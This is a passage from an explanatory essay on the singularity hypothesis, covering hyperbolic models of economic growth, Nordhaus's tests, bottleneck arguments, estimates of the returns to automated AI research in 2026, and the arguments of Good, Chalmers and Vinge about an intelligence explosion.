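Such tiny probabilities hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's checks show where it fails. He repeatedly refitted the model using only the data before a given year, then looked at where the next value fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. The four values since 1990 were all low in their predicted ranges.

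World output has recently grown much more slowly than the formula for T implies. With an e of 0.55 and 28 years to go, it should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had taken 19 years to double, an average of 3.7% a year. Starting the formula at the observed rate moves the date from 2047 to about 2069. To be on the path to 2047, output would have to be growing at nearly 9% a year by 2026.

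### Why economists usually assume steady growth

Roodman's second argument does not depend on the fit. Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Solow objected to theories in which output would exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". But if output can pay for more of every input, including technology, steady growth is no longer the normal result.

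In Roodman's worked example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can therefore add 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. After another generation, output reaches 1,764.

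This result depends on technology because people can use an idea everywhere at once, whereas two factories cannot share one machine. Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find, as long as the resources for finding them grow fast enough. Sandberg notes that growth theorists have often chosen equations that rule out explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. This judgement is reasonable for the distant future, but an equation that eventually fails can still describe the next few decades.

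Other curves fit the same history. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponentials, with each new mode of growth faster than the last. As Roodman describes it, this approach gives a next mode with a doubling time of days. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are real breaks in Hanson's model, whereas a hyperbola passes smoothly through them, and the data contain too few such events to show which curve is right.

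### What a fitted infinity means

The usual defence of these models comes from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom both Sandberg and Roodman quote. They argued that a singularity in an equation does not exist in reality, but may "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Near the fitted date, something the equation left out becomes too important to ignore.

Roodman suggests that one problem is timing, because his equations let every improvement take effect everywhere at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. The difference hardly matters when growth is 1% a year but would matter greatly at 1% an hour. Such delays would keep output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. His equations also fix the shares of output that people consume and invest, and people would probably change these in such strange conditions.

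Roodman also left out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that sunlight replenishes and production uses up, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years earlier, then exhausted the stock and collapsed. A model can therefore reproduce past acceleration without ending in infinity. Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, but he takes his results as evidence that the human economy is unstable, prone to both explosive growth and collapse.

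Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who trained as a physicist, built a similar model in 1979. In Sandberg's account, growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run out before the population becomes large, the population levels off and probably falls. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential and never reaches infinity.

The idea of a regime change explains how a curve that fits the data well can produce an impossible forecast, but it doesn't help predict when the change will come or what the next regime will be. In the only completed historical case, population growth left the hyperbolic path about sixty years before the fitted date and then slowed.

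### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the modern US economy instead of extending a curve from ancient history. He defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. He argued that because people cannot eat electronic output, cheaper computing would transform the whole economy only if information could replace labour, energy and materials.

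Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers or producers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the item that becomes cheaper takes a growing share of spending, and its rapid progress increasingly determines overall growth. If it is below 1, that item's share shrinks, and overall growth depends more on the items that improve slowly.

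Nordhaus simulated a favourable case with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stays modest for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In the limiting case that he solves exactly, the growth rate rises exponentially, but output remains finite on every date. His "singularity" is therefore explosive growth rather than a finite-time singularity.

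He first checked consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production, mostly with data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
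| Productivity growth speeds up | Peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | A rise, but a recent fall for computer equipment | Positive |
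| Poor statistics hide productivity gains from computing | No broad acceleration in industries outside computing | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend in capital's share continues, that would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and later published the study in a journal under the same title (Nordhaus, 2021).

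The tests are good evidence that computing had not caused an economic take-off by 2015, but weaker evidence about whether one will happen by 2100. Extending a straight line is a poor way to predict when a process that is supposed to accelerate will take off, and the early decades of Nordhaus's simulation look ordinary. The elasticity could also change as technology does. Data from a period when computers could do only routine tasks cannot show how easily firms would replace workers with machines able to do almost any job. Nordhaus accepted that superintelligent machines would differ from earlier inventions because they could take over automating further tasks.

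### AI workers and the old feedback

AI systems that do research could restore a feedback loop that broke in the 1960s. Until then, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argued that slower population growth had cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. A company with enough chips can double the number of copies of an AI system it runs within a year, which a country cannot do with its scientists.

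Hyperbolic growth can follow from modest assumptions. Sandberg describes a model in which the workforce is fixed and research uses both people and capital, such as laboratories and computers. Suppose that a 1% increase in research capital raises the output of new ideas by β%, and a 1% increase in existing technology raises it by θ%. In the long run capital grows in step with technology, so growth is hyperbolic if β + θ is greater than 1, even if neither is greater than 1 alone.

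If AI can do all the work that people do, the condition becomes even easier to meet. Labour is then another kind of capital, which output can buy. Doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output without any change in technology, and better technology lets each machine contribute more to building others. Growth then accelerates as long as technology keeps improving, even if each new idea is harder to find than the last. AI that improves its own software would add another feedback loop.

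Tom Davidson made this case for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which used the 30% threshold. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and added that a sudden wave of automation could raise output sharply even before the feedback took effect. After considering nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

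### How much a bottleneck limits growth

The most important economic objection is that some essential tasks may resist automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Such tasks would be bottlenecks, slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones that improve least eventually determine how fast total output grows.

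Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and machines take over a share s of the tasks, measured by their initial share of costs, and perform them in unlimited quantities at no cost. If people put the same effort as before into the remaining tasks, total output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If the freed workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − s)² times its old level.

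| Share of tasks automated | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Unlimited progress on half of all tasks would therefore only double or quadruple output. This explains how computing could become trillions of times cheaper while the economy grew at its usual pace. But the limit applies to the level of output, and if it is high, output could still grow very fast for a period. At 30% a year, output would rise tenfold in less than nine years. The limit disappears if no essential task still requires people.

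How fast automation spreads therefore matters as much as how far it eventually goes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a later paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, calls the slow tasks "weak links" and estimates their effect from the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates only slowly in that model because people still perform some of the tasks on which everything else depends. The estimate depends on the assumption that future automation will resemble past automation, which people who expect explosive growth dispute.

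Physical inputs could be bottlenecks too, since AI researchers still need experiments, and factories need energy and metal. Nordhaus was less worried about energy than many critics. He calculated that the energy needed per computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computer ENIAC. The energy needed to smelt steel or grow food has not fallen by anything close to that, so his example supports unlimited growth only for the information part of the economy.

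### Growth and productivity in late 2026

By the time AI was proving famous theorems, the US economy was growing at a strong but familiar rate. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This means the economy would grow 4.3% if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so it actually grew about 1.1% over the three months. At 4.3% a year, output doubles in about 16 years. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, it would double in less than four years, and at 30%, in less than three.

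Part of this growth came from building AI rather than using it. Axios attributed the figure's upward revision partly to business investment in the AI build-out and to consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to output, whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive.

Productivity is the more direct test, and its growth had not accelerated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This counts against the claim that explosive growth had already begun and fits the view that bottlenecks outside computing still limit how fast the economy grows.

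Neither figure can confirm or rule out hyperbolic growth at an early stage. With an e of 0.5, the formula for T gives 47 years from a starting rate of 4.3% and 95 years from a rate of 2.1%, so one unusual quarter can move the date by decades. A single year of data would not reveal the feedback either, because with the same e, a growth rate of 2.10% would rise to only 2.12% a year later, a change far too small to see in the statistics.

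## Machines that design better machines

If AI restores the old feedback between output and ideas, the first signs should appear inside AI companies, long before they show up in national accounts. A better AI system can start work on its successor within days, whereas a better harvest took a generation to produce more inventors. The third definition, the intelligence explosion, describes this faster loop.

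### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, gave the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

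The steps in Good's argument before the explosion follow almost from the definition. The explosion requires further assumptions, because Good never specified how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow even with machines doing all the work, if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

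### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers spelled out the steps that Good had left implicit. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he placed at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

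1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not need a sudden jump. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

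The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define the three kinds of AI. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but its definitions assume that a single scale can rank mice, people and machines.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reply that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a system that acted superintelligently would transform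 the world whether or not it understood anything. Neither argument shows when this will happen, but in 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise, that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI, depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, though it might run faster. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, fits the definition well, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects the second premise has to believe that human intelligence happens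 to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build.

The third premise is Good's argument again, and it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, infinitely many generations produce a total increase of about 21%. Machines design better machines in both series, so Good's argument does not show which one to expect.

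Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected the gains to grow, if anything. He compared Turing, whose designs led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing as important. This comparison is weak evidence because Turing also had an unusual education and expert colleagues, and one brilliant designer cannot show that the returns hold up over dozens of generations. Chalmers thought motivation was most likely to stop an explosion, because people or machines might choose not to build the next system.

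### Thinking faster and thinking better

Machines could also speed up the design of their successors without becoming any more intelligent. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a "speed explosion" in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that AI systems as capable as human engineers need two years of work to double computing speed. They run on the computers they design, so after the first doubling they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the following two in six months:

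2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This is the hyperbolic pattern again, with the finite-time singularity after four years.

Speed and intelligence are separate, and either could grow explosively without the other. Chalmers supposed that each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. They can do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, but they won't necessarily have ideas that a slower machine of the same intelligence would never have had.

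The series also assumes that only thinking takes time. If every new generation also needs six months of manufacturing, however fast the designers think, the intervals become 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and they approach six months instead of zero. Their total then grows without limit, and the finite-time singularity becomes exponential growth with a doubling time of about six months.

Recent arguments concentrate on software partly because a company can replace it without building a factory. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case for taking such an explosion seriously. Their co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that software has delays too, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the wait by training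 more efficiently or by improving the same model repeatedly, but nobody knows by how much.

### The returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reduced the question to a single number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let C be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

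S = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency (S) doubles when total research effort (C) doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. To double S, the total C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The extra research needed for each doubling therefore also grows by 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next. But every time S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce gives

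time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 1.35 times as long | 0.89 times as long | 0.71 times as long |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 10.7 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 9.5 months | 6 months |
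| Fourth | 29.3 months | 8.5 months | 4.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 53 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |
| All doublings together | no limit | 9.2 years | 3.4 years |

If r is 0.7, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. In the hyperbolic case, the exponent e from the previous section equals 1 − 1/r, which is 0.17 when r is 1.2 and 0.5 when r is 2. How far r exceeds 1 matters at least as much as whether it does, because an r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion in theory, but after ten doublings progress would be only 3.2 times as fast as at the start.

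These results rest on strong assumptions: that AI does every part of the research, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work without repeating one another or waiting for experiments, and that r stays constant. In fact, r must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits. Other simplifications make the loop look weaker than it might be, because companies will probably keep buying chips and a more capable system may have ideas that no number of less capable ones would have.

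Full automation would also cause a jump in research effort, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, the fragments of text that language models read and write. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. Leading companies employ only thousands. Even if r were below 1, a workforce that large could cause several years of very fast progress before the pace slowed.

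### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's best data came from computer vision, in which programs learn to recognise images. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated r there at about 1.4, meaning that each time research effort doubled, the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about 1.4 times. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the differences between past research and a fully automated laboratory. They estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their model also includes the initial jump in effort, the diminishing value of extra researchers working in parallel and the distance to the limits of software. They gave a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten would.

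Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6, which is odd because large teams usually duplicate some of their work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of discovery, the same r of 1.39 would put the tenfold speedup about 23 months after full automation.

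The underlying data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the gains credited to research may have needed the larger computers, in which case r would be lower on a fixed set of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r.

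Using a different method, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs, including computing power for experiments, had also tripled. That puts r at about 1, on the boundary. An r above 1 is therefore plausible, but these studies cannot establish it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that its supporters have backed with too little evidence. One of his main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

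The chip figures support a high r. The number of researchers increased 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of effort. Ideas did get harder to find, but r already accounts for this, and for chips it was still far above 1. It was much lower in other fields, such as American corn, where yields roughly doubled while research effort increased several times over.

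Even the chip figure, an r of five, needs a correction before anyone applies it to AI. Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, adjusted for researchers' wages. Chan and colleagues note that this spending also pays for equipment, whereas an explosion in software alone would have to come from extra research labour. The r for labour alone must therefore be lower than five, though these data do not show how much lower.

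Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in ability. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has raised programs' ratings roughly linearly. But every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure of intelligence for which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds can be rescaled into one for which it fails. The useful measure is how much AI research a system can do, which chess ratings do not measure.

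Thorstad's broader point, that growth processes usually run into limits, is hard to dispute. How much it weakens the case for an intelligence explosion depends on how much growth the explosion needs. Chalmers limited his claim to a finite number of generations, perhaps a hundred, as long as they are enough to reach superintelligence. With an r of 2, ten doublings would take little more than three years, and the consequences could be enormous even if progress then stopped. The objection is much stronger against forecasts that rely on dozens of further doublings.

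### More than one scale of intelligence

The argument depends on intelligence being a single quantity that one system can have more of than another. Chalmers offered a version that avoids this assumption by using two abilities. The first, G, must amplify itself, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more still. The second, H, is an ability that people care about, and large enough increases in G must always bring some increase in H. If G is programming ability and H is scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming ability would eventually produce an explosion in scientific reasoning.

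This fixes the logic, but each H now needs its own evidence. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A self-sustaining loop needs only the narrow abilities. Broad ones might lag far behind if they depend on data that people can collect only slowly. In mathematics and programming, models can learn by making many attempts and checking which succeed, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment's results. The most ambitious forecasts require the broad abilities to accelerate as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), for example, forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade.

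### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a larger workforce might spend most of its time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power on final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

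The effect of a computing shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can speed up progress without limit. If it is below 1, experiments become a bottleneck. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing, because every idea needs its own fixed amount of computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies divided their spending as the relative cost of the two changed. In their first model, researchers and computing were strong substitutes. In their second, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the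 scale of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity was near zero. The same data therefore support an intelligence explosion under the first model but rule it out under the second.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already use small models to predict how well larger ones will perform, and better predictions could save a lot of computing. But some improvements hardly work at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with heavy training than with light training.

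Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to a million adds nothing unless T also increases. Real progress is probably less rigid, but the example shows how limited computing power could keep even brilliant automated researchers from making further gains.

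A system that is better at picking the right experiment could ease the shortage of computing power. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls this ability "research taste" and describes it as a multiplier on computing power. If a system needs half as many experiments to learn the same thing, the effect is like doubling its supply of chips.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

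Recent tests of research taste give conflicting results. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared decisions made in AI research by human researchers and by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As Cunningham and colleagues report, the Claude Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues add that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than people which research ideas will succeed.

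*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Models were asked which of two AI safety proposals was better, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and expressed strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. Favaro and Clark looked at decisions about the next step in a piece of research, whereas *TASTE* tests judgement of whole proposals and scores it by agreement with people. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

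Company records give some idea of how much this ability is used in practice. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it measures how much computing the AI uses rather than what it achieves. OpenAI also says that nearly every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. But Chan and colleagues note that its GPT-6 model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

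Anthropic has published more direct figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The second measure is more informative, because writing code is only one part of research and people produce more code when it takes less effort. Automation was very rapid by this measure, but about three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement in August.

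### Erdil's slower view

Ege Erdil, a well-informed sceptic who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and previously worked at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would probably take decades to transform the economy.

Erdil gave his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). The most important is that a shortage of computing power could hold back AI research. Better algorithms and larger computers arrived together, so history is not evidence that researchers would have found those algorithms without the extra computing power. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that doing all of an AI researcher's job takes a wide range of abilities, and that a system with all of them would already be automating much of the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil on another obstacle, the shortage of good training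 data.

The 2026 evidence addresses some of these reasons better than others. AI took over a quarter of Anthropic's research and development while national productivity growth stayed ordinary, so partial automation of AI research has run well ahead of the general economy. But Erdil and Barnett's claim was about automating the whole job, which nobody has done. Favaro and Clark's comparison suggests that AI could get more out of each experiment by choosing better next steps. It does not show how much a laboratory could discover if its supply of chips stopped growing, which is the central question for Erdil's first reason.

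### Why partial automation is not yet a self-sustaining loop

AI can greatly speed up research without sustaining the acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Those inputs have been growing fast, so faster progress alone does not show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

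To cover partial automation, the formula for r needs a variable s, the percentage by which total research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. With full automation s is 1, but with partial automation it is usually smaller because people still do some of the work. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so the loop sustains itself only if r × s is greater than 1. If r is 1.2, s must be above 0.83.

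Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to roughly estimate whether this loop can sustain itself. They calculated that raising a model's score by one point requires software to be about 15% more efficient. Since they put the return to research at 1, each extra point must add at least 15% to research effort for the loop to keep going. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. That speedup averages about 9% per point. They would have had to work roughly eleven times as fast to reach 15%.

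The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions and is probably too high, so the loop is probably even weaker. But the threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the loop would already be just strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues agree with them that AI had not yet crossed the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

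A loop could also cross the threshold and then weaken. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even infinite progress on that stage would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

The loop might instead become much stronger late in the process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI can do more of the work it already does, while more capable AI also reduces the number of tasks left to people. That reduction can have a very large effect near the end. In the earlier table of automated tasks, going from 90% to 99% raised the limit on output at least tenfold. A laboratory's experience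 at 26% is therefore a poor guide to how strong the loop would be at 99%, or to whether the last few tasks will take months or decades to automate.

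## The point beyond which prediction fails

It is hard to predict whether the last research tasks will take months or decades to automate, and harder to predict what the world will be like after that. Vinge made this difficulty part of his definition of the singularity.

### Vinge's definition

In 1993, Vinge defined the singularity as the point where superhuman intelligence forces people to discard their models. He saw four possible routes to such intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks of computers and their users might do so together. People might also connect themselves very closely to computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly.

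The first three routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 mainly on that trend. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years.

Vinge expected existing models to fail because of an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than that by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we left the animals. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they tried to imagine specific futures and increasingly met "an opaque wall".

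Vinge also distinguished between "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong" superhumanity, a qualitatively better mind. A dog's mind running at high speed might think for the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching one human insight. His claim that prediction fails depends mostly on the strong version, because people could still understand the aims and methods of a fast human-like mind, even though they would struggle to keep up with it.

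### The argument and the chess test

The strong claim, that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, rests on a short argument:

1. To predict what a mind will do, a person must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
2. Minds far more intelligent than any person will shape the future.
3. Therefore no person can predict that future.

The first premise is only partly right, as chess shows. Someone who always knew a grandmaster's next move could play it, and would then be as strong as the grandmaster, so a weaker player cannot foresee all the moves. She can still predict that she will probably lose. An opponent 800 rating points stronger, for example, is a hundred-to-one favourite. As the gap widens, she can predict fewer of her opponent's moves but be more certain that she will lose.

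The first premise is therefore plausible for individual actions and false for outcomes. Predicting the outcome of a chess game requires knowing the rules, which player is stronger and what both players want. Outside chess, what each side wants is the hardest of these to know. Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that people could work out a good deal about a world run by superintelligence if they knew its values, and that its creators would choose those values unless they made a serious mistake. Developers still cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, so this way of predicting outcomes is less dependable than it sounds. Predicting that the stronger side will win is also of limited use to the weaker side if it cannot predict how.

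The second premise is open to doubt too. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that very intelligent beings may not want to control everything, or be able to. Humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth, depending on the meaning of "dominate", and they mostly occupy different niches.

### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

Bostrom and Nielsen took part in an exchange that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects comments from 13 of the 34 people Hanson invited, along with Vinge's replies. A two-week public discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge was used to hearing that human-level machines were impossible, but he remarked in his replies that the most frequent criticism this time was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

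Nielsen started with the meaning of "unpredictable". A forecast can be useful without being certain if it gives some outcomes a higher probability than others. Physics already rules out many outcomes, such as faster-than-light signals. People can also discover the limits of a technology long before they can build it. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions, which people forecast badly even in ordinary times.

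The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he expected a "Surge" rather than a singularity. This early version of the bottleneck argument weakens as machines take over more of the slow work.

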